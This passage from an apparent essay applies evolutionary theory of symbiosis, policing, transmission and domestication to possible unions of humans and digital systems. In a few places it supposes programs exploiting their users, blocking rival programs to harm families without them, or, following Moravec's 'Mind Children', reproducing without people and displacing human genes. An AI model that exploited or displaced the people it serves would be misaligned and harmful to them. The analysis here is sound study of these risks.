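The first term is what the member has left after contributing to policing. The second is its share of the group's output, of which a fraction A doesn't depend on grabbing because the group divides that part equally. The third is what the group produces when policing blocks a fraction A of the grabbing.

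Suppose nobody polices yet. Everyone grabs at 1 − r and has a fitness of r. A member that begins to police pays c times r for each unit, since the cost comes out of a fitness of r. Its group's average policing rises by r units, because related members tend to police too, and each of these units restores 1 − r of what grabbing had destroyed. Policing therefore spreads when r(1 − r) is greater than cr, which simplifies to

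r < 1 − c.

Low relatedness works against self-restraint but favours policing, which adds little where relatives already hold back. *The evolution of competition and policing* cites data on vespid wasps that agree with this prediction, in which the most policing occurs in the groups with the lowest relatedness.

With c = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the stable amount of policing, A, is 1/c − 1/(1 − r), or about 0.67, and each member's fitness rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The effective correlation among members, A + (1 − A)r, rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so policing can have much of the effect of kinship. However, the tendency to grab doubles from 0.75 to 1.5, because grabbing has no direct penalty in this version and policing blocks most of its effects. A group that grabbed at 1.5 without policing would destroy its resource. Frank compares this tendency to the internal pressure of a deep-sea fish, which makes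 the fish burst at the surface. A union that relied on policing could therefore fail badly if the policing stopped.

In Frank's model, policing starts easily because it takes away a fraction of a member's fitness, which is almost nothing when selfishness has left everyone with almost no fitness. El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010) relaxed this assumption in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing* and found that selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness. A simplified calculation shows why. If each unit of policing lowers fitness by a fixed amount c, policing spreads only when r(1 − r) is greater than c, where r is relatedness. With c = 0.1, r must lie between about 0.11 and 0.89. Among unrelated members, for whom r is 1/n in a group of n, policing could then start only in groups of eight or fewer.

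El Mouden and her colleagues also found that policing is less favoured in large groups, and that complete policing does not evolve unless it recovers everything the group loses to selfishness. But policing is easier to maintain than to start. This is somewhat encouraging for a union that people set up deliberately, because they could accept initial losses that would keep policing from evolving by natural selection.

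Members with more resources also tend to do the policing. Frank (1996) showed that even small differences in resources are enough to cause this, because better-off members lose a smaller share of their fitness by policing. If one partner is much stronger, it may domesticate the other. The model does not show whether people or digital systems would be stronger.

The best-known example of policing, in honeybees, is a poor guide to unions of unlike partners. Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid. Frank explains this by kinship, because when a queen has mated with more than two males, workers are more closely related to her sons than to other workers' sons. Policing can evolve without making the colony more efficient, but in the model in *Evolution of worker policing* (2016), small changes in colony efficiency determine whether policing spreads and whether it lasts.

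### Lotteries, partner choice and sanctions

A fair lottery removes the benefit of grabbing without anyone monitoring it. The main biological example is meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. An animal has two copies of each chromosome, and each copy normally has the same chance of entering a given egg or sperm. In Frank's equation, the share z/Z becomes 1 for everyone, so fitness is 1 − Z and more grabbing only reduces what the group produces.

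Some chromosomes get into more than half of an organism's eggs or sperm, which geneticists call meiotic drive. Natural selection favors genes elsewhere in the genome that suppress the drive, because a driving chromosome often carries harmful genes with it. Egbert Leigh, who first explained fair meiosis this way, called the result a "parliament of genes".

A lottery can reduce conflict among symbionts competing for a place in the host's offspring, but the conflict between symbionts and host needs another solution. A host could set aside a random sample of its symbionts early in life to pass on to its offspring. The rest could then spread their genes only by helping the host to breed. Similarly, if a family ran several versions of an assistant program and drew lots to decide which one a child would receive, a version would gain nothing by crowding out the others. But all the versions might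 still take too much of the family's money or attention.

Partner choice can create a correlation, r, between unlike partners. In a game that Frank uses, a player from each of two populations decides whether to contribute to a joint venture. A player that keeps its resource gets 1. If both contribute, each gets b, which is greater than 1, and a player that contributes alone gets nothing. Contributing is worthwhile when the chance that the partner also contributes is greater than 1/b. When contributors are rare, they meet one another often enough to spread only if r is greater than 1/b. If b is 3, a contributor has to meet another contributor more than a third of the time.

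Once contributing is common, no correlation is needed to maintain it, and partners may come to depend on each other. However, cooperation is often less secure than in this game, where a player that withholds its resource gets 1 whether or not its partner contributes, and so never benefits from cheating. When cheating is beneficial, cooperation can break down even after it has become common.

Sanctions make cheating less profitable by linking rewards to performance. Legumes, for example, give more resources to the root bacteria that cooperate more. West and colleagues expect even unrelated symbionts to cooperate at a high level under sanctions, but they doubt that sanctions can suppress competition enough for a full transition.

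Punishing a cheat can bring the punisher no immediate benefit, and then it has to pay off later. Frank analysed this with a model of ostracism in which cooperative members expel selfish ones after a first period and do better in the second. Expulsion spreads from zero when

c < K(d − r)/(1 − d),

where c is the cost of punishing, d is the cost of cooperating and K is the weight of the second period relative to the first. With no second period K is zero, and punishment cannot spread at any positive cost. Partners that rarely meet again are therefore unlikely to evolve it.

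A host also has to detect cheating before it can punish it. According to West and colleagues, signals between partners are reliable if they cannot be faked, if they are costly to fake, or if the partners share an interest. Partners that still need sanctions don't fully share an interest, so their signals must meet one of the other two conditions. Either may be hard to guarantee with software, since a program can display almost any message with little effort. Users can more easily judge results they can check themselves, such as whether a navigation program got them to the right address.

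### How transmission changes what benefits a symbiont

A symbiont that depends on its host's offspring has less to gain from harming the host. The following model illustrates this with an invented formula. A symbiont exploits its host at a level x between 0 and 1. A share v of its opportunities to spread is vertical, through the host's offspring, and the remaining 1 − v is horizontal, through unrelated hosts. The symbiont's fitness is

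v(1 − x) + (1 − v)√x.

Exploitation reduces the host's offspring in proportion to x, which lowers the vertical part. It also gives the symbiont more copies to send to other hosts, but with diminishing returns, which the square root represents. Fitness is highest when another small increase in x adds nothing:

−v + (1 − v)/(2√x) = 0, so x = ((1 − v)/(2v))².

If this comes to more than 1, the best level for the symbiont is 1.

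| Vertical share (v) | Symbiont's best level of exploitation (x) | Host offspring, compared with no exploitation |
|---:|---:|---:|
| up to 1/3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 99.7% |

A symbiont can become nearly harmless without entirely vertical transmission, but the vertical share must be considerable, since a share of a third has no effect in this example. The exact numbers depend on the formula. If horizontal spread rose in direct proportion to x, the best level would jump from 1 to 0 as v passed one half. But whenever exploitation reduces the host's offspring and increases horizontal spread, a larger vertical share favours less exploitation.

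Most software spreads by download, so its v is close to zero and the model would predict maximum exploitation. That prediction assumes exploitation helps a program reach new users. If people can recognise and avoid exploitative programs, horizontal spread falls as exploitation (x) rises, and restraint becomes the better strategy even when v is zero.

Vertical transmission alone does not stop symbionts from competing inside the host. Frank's first model also applies to the symbionts. If they are a clone, r is 1 and they have nothing to gain from grabbing. If the host carries two unrelated strains in equal numbers, r is 0.5, the stable level of grabbing is 0.5, and the symbionts produce half as much as a clone would. *The Evolution of Collective Restraint* examines policing among plasmids, small pieces of DNA inside bacteria. These plasmids cannot transfer themselves to another bacterium, but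 they can still compete within their own.

Inheritance from one parent keeps different strains apart. Children get their mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy, almost entirely from their mothers, so two parental lineages rarely meet in one body. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, counts conflict between such lineages among those that complex cells had to resolve before they could form bodies. But inheritance from one parent can create another conflict. Genes that pass only through mothers don't spread through a host's sons or pollen, and in some plants such genes make the host unable to produce pollen. Sons would likewise not help spread a program that parents passed only to their daughters.

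One-parent inheritance is also difficult to explain by natural selection. Frank reports an objection by the geneticist Rolf Hoekstra that when a host prevents mixing, its symbionts may take many generations to evolve to be less competitive. The host itself gets no benefit, so selection would not favour the change for that reason. Preventing mixing could benefit the host immediately if mixing lets in harmful parasites, or if symbionts become more aggressive as soon as they encounter another strain. Leaf-cutter ants, for instance, remove foreign strains from their fungus gardens because mixed strains can yield less.

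People can plan ahead, so they could adopt a rule of inheritance before it brought any benefit. They would still have to enforce it, because a family that broke the rule might gain a better program at once, while the harm to everyone else came much later.

### What else a transition requires

Cooperation can persist for a very long time without a transition. West and colleagues divide a transition into two steps, in which members first form a cooperative group and the group then becomes a new individual. During the second step, the members divide their labour, communicate to coordinate it and lose the ability to reproduce apart, while conflict among them becomes negligible. Division of labour is favoured when returns accelerate, for instance when a member that spends twice as long on a task achieves more than twice as much. Dependence usually follows from extreme specialisation, but it can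 also begin when small asexual populations of symbionts lose mildly useful genes by chance. If the host takes over the lost functions, neither side can easily go back.

A large benefit from cooperation does not remove conflict. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours helping when rB > C, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, B is the benefit to the recipient and C is the cost to the helper. With r = 0.1, helping evolves if the benefit is twenty times the cost, but the two still have different interests because the helper would do better by spending the same effort on closer kin. Within species, West and colleagues find full transitions only where groups were clones or families with lifelong monogamy. In both cases, a helper is as closely related to the offspring it helps to raise as it would be to its own.

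Partners of different kinds never have this equality, so they start with a different problem. *Evolutionary Connectionism* explains that in Queller's fraternal transitions, which unite similar units, selection changes how much groups mix, for example by starting every group from one cell. In egalitarian transitions, which unite different kinds of units, selection must link lineages that used to pass to the next generation separately, typically by replacing horizontal transmission with vertical transmission.

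West and colleagues suggest that vertical transmission of clonal symbionts suppresses conflict between unlike partners, as monogamy and clonality do among relatives. They call many of their ideas tentative and note that there is no formal theory of when conflict between species disappears. The toy model above does not fill that gap because it leaves out host evolution and treats v as fixed. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) expects that independently evolving AI lineages would need the same mechanisms as biological symbionts, such as policing, sanctions or partner choice.

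### Ecological scaffolding

Explanations of how groups become evolutionary individuals risk being circular. Selection among groups requires groups that reproduce, but group reproduction is a complex trait that seems to need selection among groups to evolve. In 2020, Andrew Black, Pierrick Bourrat and Paul Rainey proposed a solution they call ecological scaffolding, in which an outside structure makes groups reproduce before they have evolved any means of doing so.

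Rainey explains the idea with a pond in which oxygen is plentiful only at the surface. Single cells settle on reeds and grow into mats, which stay at the surface only because they are attached to the reeds. The reeds stand too far apart for the mats to merge. A mat eventually grows too heavy and sinks, and a cell from another mat may drift to the empty reed and start a new one. Because each mat grows from a single cell, the new mat resembles its parent. The mats now vary, reproduce and inherit traits, although the cells have not evolved anything to make this happen.

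Suppose a mat sends out one successful founder every ten days on average. A mat of fast-growing cells sinks after five days, so it leaves an average of half a daughter mat. A mat of slower cells lasts twenty days and leaves two. The fast cells outcompete the slow ones on any reed they share, but the slow ones spread across the pond. Selection can then favour cells that produce founders more reliably, until the mats have a life cycle of their own and no longer need the reeds.

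The same process could in principle join unlike partners. Rainey imagines communities of two kinds of bacteria, where at first only one daughter community in ten has the same mixture as its parent. If a mutation makes the two kinds interact so that half the daughters resemble the parent, communities with the mutation soon take over. In an experiment with this design, selection among communities kept both kinds in the mixture even though one grew faster. *Individuality Through Ecology* notes that most models and experiments on scaffolding so far concern fraternal transitions, but adds that one partner can serve as the scaffold for another.

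A scaffold works only if selection among groups can keep up with selection inside them. Tumour cells, for example, usually die with the patient, but they multiply anyway because cells divide many times within one human life. The difference in speed would be very large in a human-digital pair. A program that changed once a week would go through more than 1,500 versions in a 30-year human generation. Unless something restricted those changes, the program could evolve far from the version that had suited the family long before selection among families had any effect.

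### When is a transition complete?

Biologists disagree about what marks the end of a transition. Richard Michod's criterion is decoupled fitness, meaning that the group's fitness is no longer the average fitness of its members. In some volvocine algae, large cells reproduce and small cells beat their flagella. A small cell would have no descendants on its own, but the colony would sink without such cells. In *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Shelton and Michod (2020) use the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, to examine what selection means at the group and individual levels.

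Bourrat and other critics object that the fitness of a colony and the fitness of its cells cannot diverge if biologists count both over the same period. If a colony of 100 cells leaves two colonies of 100 cells, the number of colonies has doubled and so has the number of cells. The change is in how well a cell would do outside the colony, which is a useful measure of the cell's dependence on the colony but not a second, independent fitness.

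Peter Godfrey-Smith's criterion is shared reproduction, which he treats as a matter of degree. He asks whether each new group starts from a narrow bottleneck, whether only some parts can found new groups, and how integrated the whole is. In *Scaffolding individuality*, Griesemer and Shavit (2023) likewise define a transition as joining a new reproducing collective while losing the capacity to reproduce independently. But they warn of circularity, because biologists use individuality, inheritance and units of selection to identify the process that produces them.

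West and colleagues also require the absence of serious conflict, and Bourke's definition of an individual includes "attenuated within-individual conflict", so both allow some conflict. Bourke distinguishes potential conflict, in which the members' genetic interests differ, from actual conflict, in which the members act on that difference. Honeybee workers would benefit from raising full sisters rather than half-sisters, but they cannot tell them apart effectively, so the conflict remains potential.

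The biologist Jacobus Boomsma gives conflict a much smaller role. In his view, transitions begin only in closed groups whose founders are committed for life, where helpers have no conflict over helping. For the complex cell, his test is whether the host encloses its partner entirely and the two reproduce together. Bourke agrees that multicellular bodies began without conflict, but argues that this was possible only because earlier transitions had suppressed conflicts among genes and between the cell and its mitochondria. He also says that insect families had conflicts from the start, for example over which daughter would replace the queen.

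One way to reconcile these positions would be to judge each trait separately. An ant colony might count as an individual when it forages but not when queen and workers disagree over how many males to raise. But *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* finds that conflict over one trait can push other traits away from their best values, even traits on which all the parties agree. The agreed traits escape this effect only if mutations can change them without altering the disputed ones.

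A human-digital pair could meet some of these criteria but not others. If a program were copied only from parents to children, and people could still raise children without it, conflict would be low and the pair would reproduce together, but the human partner would not be dependent. If nobody could raise children without the program, but it also spread freely by download, people would depend on it completely, yet it could still gain copies by exploiting them. West and colleagues would count neither case as a completed transition.

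## What symbioses, takeovers and domestication in nature show

According to the theory so far, partners of different kinds are most likely to merge when the symbiont passes from host parent to host offspring. Biologists can check this against partnerships that evolved independently in many groups of organisms. If symbionts inherited this way tend to merge with their hosts even in distantly related groups, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

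Such comparisons cannot establish cause on their own. If hosts depend heavily on the symbionts they inherit, inheritance may have produced the dependence, or hosts that already needed a symbiont may have evolved ways to pass it to their offspring. Comparisons also miss most lineages that died out. Suppose 20 of 100 lineages of helpful bacteria turn into parasites, and 18 of those 20 then go extinct. A biologist who examines the 82 survivors will count two changes to parasitism instead of 20.

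### Inherited symbionts and dependent hosts

*The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) compiles experiments in which researchers removed bacteria from a host and measured how much worse the host did. The data cover 106 symbioses between 58 kinds of bacteria and 89 host species, including insects, plants, fungi and worms.

| Bacteria removed | Average fall in host fitness |
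|---|---:|
| Vertically transmitted | 52% |
| Horizontally transmitted | 21% |
| Supplying nutrients | 43% |
| Defending the host | 28% |
| Vertically transmitted and supplying nutrients | 61% |
| Horizontally transmitted and supplying nutrients | 19% |

Hosts depend more on bacteria that feed them than on bacteria that defend them, perhaps because they need nutrients in every generation but defense only when enemies are present. Fisher and colleagues warn that this difference could also come from the experiments, because researchers may have exposed hosts to unnatural numbers of enemies.

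The effect of transmission is less certain than the averages suggest. After allowing for species' shared ancestry, Fisher and colleagues estimated a difference of nearly 40 percentage points, but the 95 per cent credible intervals just included zero. When they used only fecundity measurements and allowed for the hosts' ancestry, the interval ran from 12 to 87 points.

There are also clear exceptions. The giant tubeworm *Riftia* picks up its bacteria from the sea in each generation and cannot live without them. Aphids pass the bacterium *Regiella* to their young very reliably, yet do about as well without it. Among the 54 symbioses whose age is known, hosts were no more dependent in the older ones.

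Fisher and colleagues included only bacteria with a reported benefit, so their results do not show whether inheritance makes bacteria beneficial. *The evolution of transmission mode* provides more direct evidence from 127 kinds of bacteria that live with hosts. Of the 14 that spread only from parent to offspring, 11 were mutualists and three were parasites.

### How a bacterium became the mitochondrion

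The complex cell arose from a merger in which the bacterial ancestor of the mitochondrion came to live inside an archaeon, a member of the other major group of simple microbes. No lineage from the intermediate stages survives, so biologists have to reconstruct those stages from genes.

*Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (Kay, Spang and colleagues, 2025) dates gene duplications that happened before the last common ancestor of all complex cells. The two copies of a duplicated gene gradually become different, so the size of the difference indicates when the duplication happened. Fossils helped to convert the differences into years. In 135 gene family trees, about 85 per cent of the duplications of archaeal genes came before the bacterium joined the host, around 2.2 billion years ago. Kay and colleagues conclude that the host already had a nucleus and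 an internal skeleton. The last common ancestor lived 1.67 to 1.8 billion years ago, so some 400 to 500 million years may have passed between the merger and that ancestor.

In a reply, *Eukaryogenesis* objects that these conclusions rest on one type of analysis, and calls it premature to discard models in which the merger itself led to the complex cell. If Kay and colleagues are right, the bacterium joined a host that already had much of the machinery it later used to control the bacterium. On the rival view, the partners developed that machinery together.

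The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost its independence as its genes disappeared or moved to the nucleus. When a symbiont breaks open, some of its DNA can end up in the host's chromosomes. A transferred gene can replace the original only if its protein gets back into the symbiont. Most of these proteins carry a tag that binds to receptors on the mitochondrion's surface, and they then pass through channels in the membranes. Once the transferred gene supplies the mitochondrion with the protein, a mutation can destroy the original gene without harming the cell.

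*Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024) reports that most biologists use protein import to distinguish organelles, which are permanent parts of the cell, from symbionts. A symbiont that takes only nutrients from its host could in theory live elsewhere on the right diet, but an organelle could not because it also needs proteins that only the host makes.

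Mitochondria contain more than 1,000 different proteins, according to *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition*, and their own DNA encodes about 1 per cent of them. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* estimates that mitochondrial DNA encoded at least 69 proteins in the last common ancestor of complex cells. In humans it encodes 13. *The Effects of Rapid Mitochondrial Gene Loss on Organellar Proteomes* explains that gene loss has almost stopped in many animals, most of which have had the same 37 mitochondrial genes since before the Cambrian period. In flowering plants, even closely related species can differ in which mitochondrial genes they have.

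The nucleus came to control the whole cell, but it contains genes from bacteria as well as from the host. *Unraveling the Origins of LUCA and LECA on the Tree of Life* cites a count in which bacteria contributed 53 per cent of the genes in complex cells that do not photosynthesise. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, which argues for a larger archaeal share, notes that the archaeal genes mostly copy and read genetic information. So although the bacterium lost the ability to reproduce by itself, some of its genes became part of the system that controls it.

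Such mergers are rare but have happened more than once. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired a photosynthetic bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. The bacterium has since lost about two thirds of its genes and imports hundreds of proteins. It divides in step with the amoeba, so each daughter cell receives one. Sørensen and colleagues describe a similar organelle that supplies a marine alga with nitrogen.

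Gene transfer was possible because both partners used DNA and almost the same genetic code. A human cell cannot run a computer program, so people and digital systems could not merge through gene transfer. They would have to become dependent on each other in some other way, and that dependence might be easier to reverse.

### Conflict after merger

The partners in a complex cell still have conflicts. In wild thyme and many other plants, a mitochondrial gene stops some individuals from making pollen, a condition called cytoplasmic male sterility. These plants can use the saved resources to make more seeds. If they set 105 seeds each and normal plants set 100, the gene spreads, because mitochondria usually pass only through seeds.

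Nuclear genes are passed on through both pollen and seeds, and on average gain equally from each. A nuclear gene that stopped pollen production would therefore spread only if the plant set more than about 200 seeds. In many species, nuclear "restorer" genes have evolved that block the mitochondrial gene that stops pollen production. This conflict between nucleus and mitochondria persists after two billion years together, even though it concerns a single trait and neither partner can leave.

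*Wolbachia* is a more troublesome exception because it is still a bacterium and clearly manipulates its hosts. It lives in the cells of many insects and passes from mothers to offspring in the egg, so sons do not pass it on. *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis* (2011) describes strains that bias the host's offspring towards daughters. Others cause cytoplasmic incompatibility, in which the sperm of infected males kills the eggs of uninfected females but not those of infected females.

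A simple calculation shows how this helps *Wolbachia* to spread. Suppose that a fraction p of the insects carry it, that mothers always pass it on, and that infection costs a female a fraction s of her offspring. An uninfected female who mates at random loses a fraction p of hers, so *Wolbachia* spreads when

p > s.

With s = 0.1, an infected female leaves 90 offspring instead of a possible 100. If 5 per cent of the population is infected, uninfected females leave 95 and the infection declines. If 30 per cent is infected, they leave 70 and the infection spreads, although the population would do better without it.

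The earlier toy model of transmission assumes that a vertically transmitted symbiont can harm only its own host's offspring, but *Wolbachia* benefits by reducing the number of offspring that uninfected hosts have. A program handed down in families could benefit in a similar way if it made life harder for families without it, for instance by blocking messages from rival programs.

Vertical transmission can still make *Wolbachia* less harmful to its carriers. *From Parasite to Mutualist* (Weeks and colleagues, 2007) reports that infected fruit flies in California originally laid 15 to 20 per cent fewer eggs than uninfected ones, but about two decades later laid roughly 10 per cent more. The bacterium still manipulated the flies' reproduction by causing incompatibility.

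### Cancers that escaped their hosts

Some partners begin as part of another organism. Rainey discusses transmissible cancers, which started as ordinary body cells and now pass from one animal to another. A venereal tumour of dogs spreads mainly through mating, and Tasmanian devils pass on a facial tumour when they bite each other. Some shellfish have similar cancers. These cell lines mutate and undergo natural selection over many generations of hosts, so they are Darwinian populations in their own right.

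Tumour cell lines that spread between animals became parasites even though they began with almost the same genes as the rest of their first host's body. Such close kinship would normally favour restraint, but a line that can reach other animals lives mostly among unrelated hosts and no longer depends on its first host's survival or breeding.

Transmissible cancers did not become fully independent of their hosts either. *Mitochondrial Capture by a Transmissible Cancer* (Rebbeck, Leroi and Burt, 2011) reports that a transmissible dog tumour sometimes acquired mitochondria from its hosts, perhaps because its own had accumulated harmful mutations.

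Digital systems also arose within human life instead of joining it from outside. Rainey uses the cancers to show that a lineage that arose this way can come to harm its source, but he does not think it must. It could also become part of how its host reproduces. Which of these happens depends less on where the lineage came from than on whether it can spread without its source.

### How often mutualisms fail

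Many models predict that mutualisms will be fragile, because a symbiont that stops helping its host keeps the resources that helping would use. *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis* tested this on a family tree of 350 kinds of bacteria. Of the 72 changes in lifestyle on the tree, only one was from mutualism to parasitism and one from mutualism to free living.

In *Evolutionary origins and diversification of proteobacterial mutualists*, Sachs, Skophammer and colleagues (2013) studied the Proteobacteria using an evolutionary tree of 405 kinds of bacteria. They inferred 38 origins of mutualism, 25 of them from parasites, and only two returns to parasitism. Other methods of reconstruction gave between two and seven returns, but under all of them parasites became mutualists more often than the reverse.

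In 29 of the 38 cases, Sachs and colleagues found no sign that hosts passed the resulting mutualists to their offspring. A parasite can therefore become helpful while still spreading between unrelated hosts. This is somewhat encouraging for software, most of which also spreads that way. However, the bacteria might have remained mutualists only because their hosts could reject or punish bad partners.

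But the mutualisms that survive today may give too favourable a picture. *Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis* raises the possibility that mutualists often turn parasitic and then die out. Sachs and colleagues also estimated that mutualist lineages go extinct faster than they split into new ones, so their numbers hold up because new mutualists keep evolving from other bacteria. Extinction rates inferred from living species are uncertain, but if this estimate is right, a mutualism that rarely turns parasitic can still be short-lived.

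The host can also change. Most plants trade sugar for phosphorus with arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which grow in their roots. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* (Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,736 species of seed plants and found about 25 separate losses of this partnership in more than 350 million years. The losses lasted only where the plants had an alternative, such as other fungi, nitrogen-fixing bacteria or the ability to digest insects. Some lineages acquired the alternative before they lost the fungus and some afterwards.

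Werner and colleagues estimated that all plants with neither mycorrhizal fungi nor an alternative, including the cabbage order, had appeared within the past 30 million years. *Helotiales fungi as potential nutritional partners for non-mycorrhizal plants* cites a much earlier date for the cabbage family's loss of these fungi, 88 to 97 million years ago. Either plants can manage without a substitute for longer than Werner and colleagues thought, or the cabbage family has partners that biologists had overlooked. The later study set out to test the second possibility.

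Some hosts evolve to exploit their partners. Wang, Jacquemyn and colleagues (2021), in *Symbiont switching and trophic mode shifts in Orchidaceae*, estimate that orchids have moved at least 17 times from making their own food towards living off their fungi. The orchid is the larger and slower-breeding partner, so exploitation does not require rapid evolution.

### Domestication

Modern cattle breeding shows how far one partner can control the other's reproduction. Artificial insemination lets one bull father many thousands of calves. *A limited number of Y chromosome lineages is present in North American Holsteins* (Yue, Dechow and Liu, 2015) traced almost all the breed's male lines to two bulls born in the 1960s. A farmer can prevent conflict over mates without sharing the cattle's interests.

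Domesticated animals have become extremely numerous. Greenspoon and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, estimated the total weight of the mammals now alive:

| Group | Million tonnes |
|---|---:|
| Livestock | 630 |
| Humans | 390 |
| Wild mammals in the sea | 40 |
| Wild mammals on land | 20 |

People and livestock make up about 94 per cent of the mass of all mammals. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated that the mass of wild mammals has fallen about sixfold since before the large extinctions that humans helped to cause, while the mass of all mammals has risen about fourfold. Cooperation between people and a few species therefore accompanied the displacement of many others. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in 1627, while its domesticated descendants spread around the world.

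A domesticated partner can decline sharply even when it is numerous. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules shortly before 1920. Tractors and cars then took over most of their work, people bred fewer of them, and by 1960 about 3 million were left. The population fell because people controlled the breeding and had found a substitute, not because the machines competed with the animals for food. A plant can likewise abandon its fungi once it has another source of phosphorus.

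Domestication also changes the species in control. In populations with a long history of dairying, many adults can digest milk because natural selection favoured genetic variants that allow it. Some writers describe AI as a domesticated product, since people choose which systems to copy. If the comparison holds, people would keep control of how AI reproduces but still become adapted to it.

### When one hereditary system replaces another

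Both partners in a biological symbiosis usually have genes made of DNA. Digital code is a different medium of inheritance, so changes from one medium to another may be a closer precedent than symbiosis.

Most researchers who study the origin of life think that RNA stored genetic information before DNA did. The evidence is indirect, because no cell with an RNA genome survives. Cells still make the building blocks of DNA by altering those of RNA, and the part of the ribosome that joins amino acids into proteins is made of RNA. DNA is chemically more stable than RNA, and its second strand helps cells repair damage to the first.

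RNA lost its role as the main store of genetic information but kept others, such as carrying instructions from DNA to the protein-making machinery. The bases of RNA and DNA pair by nearly the same rules, so an enzyme can copy a sequence from RNA into DNA. Lineages could therefore move their genes from RNA to DNA without losing them.

The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed a more drastic replacement in *Genetic Takeover and the Mineral Origins of Life* (1982). He thought RNA was too complicated to have formed without help from earlier organisms, and suggested that the first genes were patterns in clay crystals. A growing crystal might repeat its pattern, and when it broke, the pieces would carry the pattern on. Some clays might also have promoted the formation of organic molecules that helped the clay grow or stay in place. Selection would have made these molecules more elaborate until one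 kind, perhaps similar to RNA, could be a template for its own copies. The organic system would then have worked better than the clay, and later organisms would have stopped using clay.

In this account, no information passes from the clay to RNA. The organisms have an unbroken line of ancestors, but their original genes disappear. Every step before the last can benefit the clay, because the organic molecules spread at first by helping it multiply. If such a takeover is possible, a mutualism that works well today is poor evidence that one partner won't later displace the other.

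There is little evidence that nucleic acids took over from clay crystals as the genetic material of early life. Bullard and colleagues tested whether crystals of an organic salt passed on their patterns of defects (*Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis*, 2007). The daughter crystals acquired so many new defects that inheritance was unreliable. Other minerals might do better, but nobody has shown a clay evolving by natural selection.

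The roboticist Hans Moravec applied the idea to machines in *Mind Children* (1988). Genes produced brains that could sustain culture, and people used culture to build machines that helped them. Moravec expected that machines would eventually maintain and reproduce themselves without people, and would thereby displace DNA. He was fairly content with this prospect because he regarded the machines as our descendants.

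Whether the machines would be our descendants depends on what has to survive. Text, designs and scientific knowledge can move into digital form, as genes could move from RNA to DNA. Human genes would be replaced, as clay crystals were by nucleic acids in Cairns-Smith's hypothesis. Moravec's argument also requires machines that can reproduce without human labour, which corresponds to a large m in the earlier model of dependence. Cairns-Smith's hypothesis makes such a takeover conceivable, but we can't use an unconfirmed event at the origin of life to estimate how likely one is now.

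### Culture and the birth rate

Culture already gives people a second system of inheritance. People learn language, skills and values from each other, and these can spread even if they lead people to have fewer children. Carmel and colleagues mention a stronger claim, that culture now bypasses genetic evolution in humans and weakens our capacity to adapt genetically.

In *Not by Genes Alone* (2005), cultural evolution researchers Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd describe low fertility as a likely conflict between culture and genes. People learn from teachers, employers and celebrities as well as parents. Those who postpone having children for education and a career are more likely to reach these positions, so others may copy their preference for a small family.

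Suppose that 50 couples want small families and have one child each, while 50 want large families and have three. If children copy their parents, only 25 per cent of the next generation will want small families. If they copy their teachers instead, and 80 per cent of teachers want small families, the share rises to 80 per cent. Copying teachers is the cultural equivalent of horizontal transmission, and it lets the preference spread even though the people who hold it have fewer children.

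A small family might still be good for genetic fitness if its children did so well that they left more descendants later. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society*. They followed the descendants of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. Children from smaller families did better at school and earned more, as did later generations, but this success did not lead to more descendants.

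This result is consistent with a conflict between culture and genes, but it doesn't prove Richerson and Boyd's explanation, because contraception, housing costs and falling child mortality also affect the birth rate. Richerson and Boyd point to religious communities such as the Amish, who limit outside influence, educate their own children and have large families. The comparison supports their view, although the Amish differ from their neighbours in many other ways.

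Digital replicators could also reduce the human population without taking energy, land or food, if digital media spread preferences or habits that leave people with fewer children. Digital media cannot have started the decline in fertility, however, since birth rates in much of Europe were already falling in the nineteenth century. Rainey observes that elements of culture such as tools, language and customs can change the course of human evolution while still depending on the populations that maintain them.

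### Blackmore's third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore argues that technology may end this dependence. In *The Meme Machine* (1999) she developed Dawkins's idea of the meme, a piece of culture that people copy from one another, and treated it as a second replicator after the gene. In *Evolution's third replicator* (2009) she proposed that digital information is a third replicator when machines copy, vary and select it. She called the units of this information "temes" and later "tremes".

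Blackmore sees a pattern in which one replicator produces the machinery that copies the next. Genes produced brains that could imitate, and memes then led people to build computers. She thinks it does not matter that people designed the computers for their own purposes, because a replicator evolves in ways that favour its own copying, whether or not anyone else benefits.

The case for computer files as a third replicator, after genes and memes, is in one respect stronger than the case for memes, because a file has clear boundaries and machines copy it almost without error. The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects to memes because people seldom copy an idea exactly. They rebuild it from what they saw or heard and what they already know. Richerson and Boyd also doubt that culture consists of units that behave like genes, though they think culture evolves.

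Digital information is less clearly a new replicator. A recipe remains the same recipe whether it spreads by speech, print or automatic copying between servers, and Lewontin's conditions for natural selection do not depend on who makes the copies. Blackmore's distinction is more useful as a measure of human control. When people choose which recipes to forward, the ones that spread will mostly be ones somebody wanted to share, but when a program chooses, a recipe can spread because of features that no person noticed or wanted.

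## Experiments that change how living partners reproduce

Comparisons between species cannot separate cause from effect. In an experiment, a researcher can take one pair of organisms, change how the symbiont reaches its next host, and see what evolves. Most of these experiments use microbes, which can go through more than a hundred generations in a few weeks.

### Opening and closing the route to new hosts

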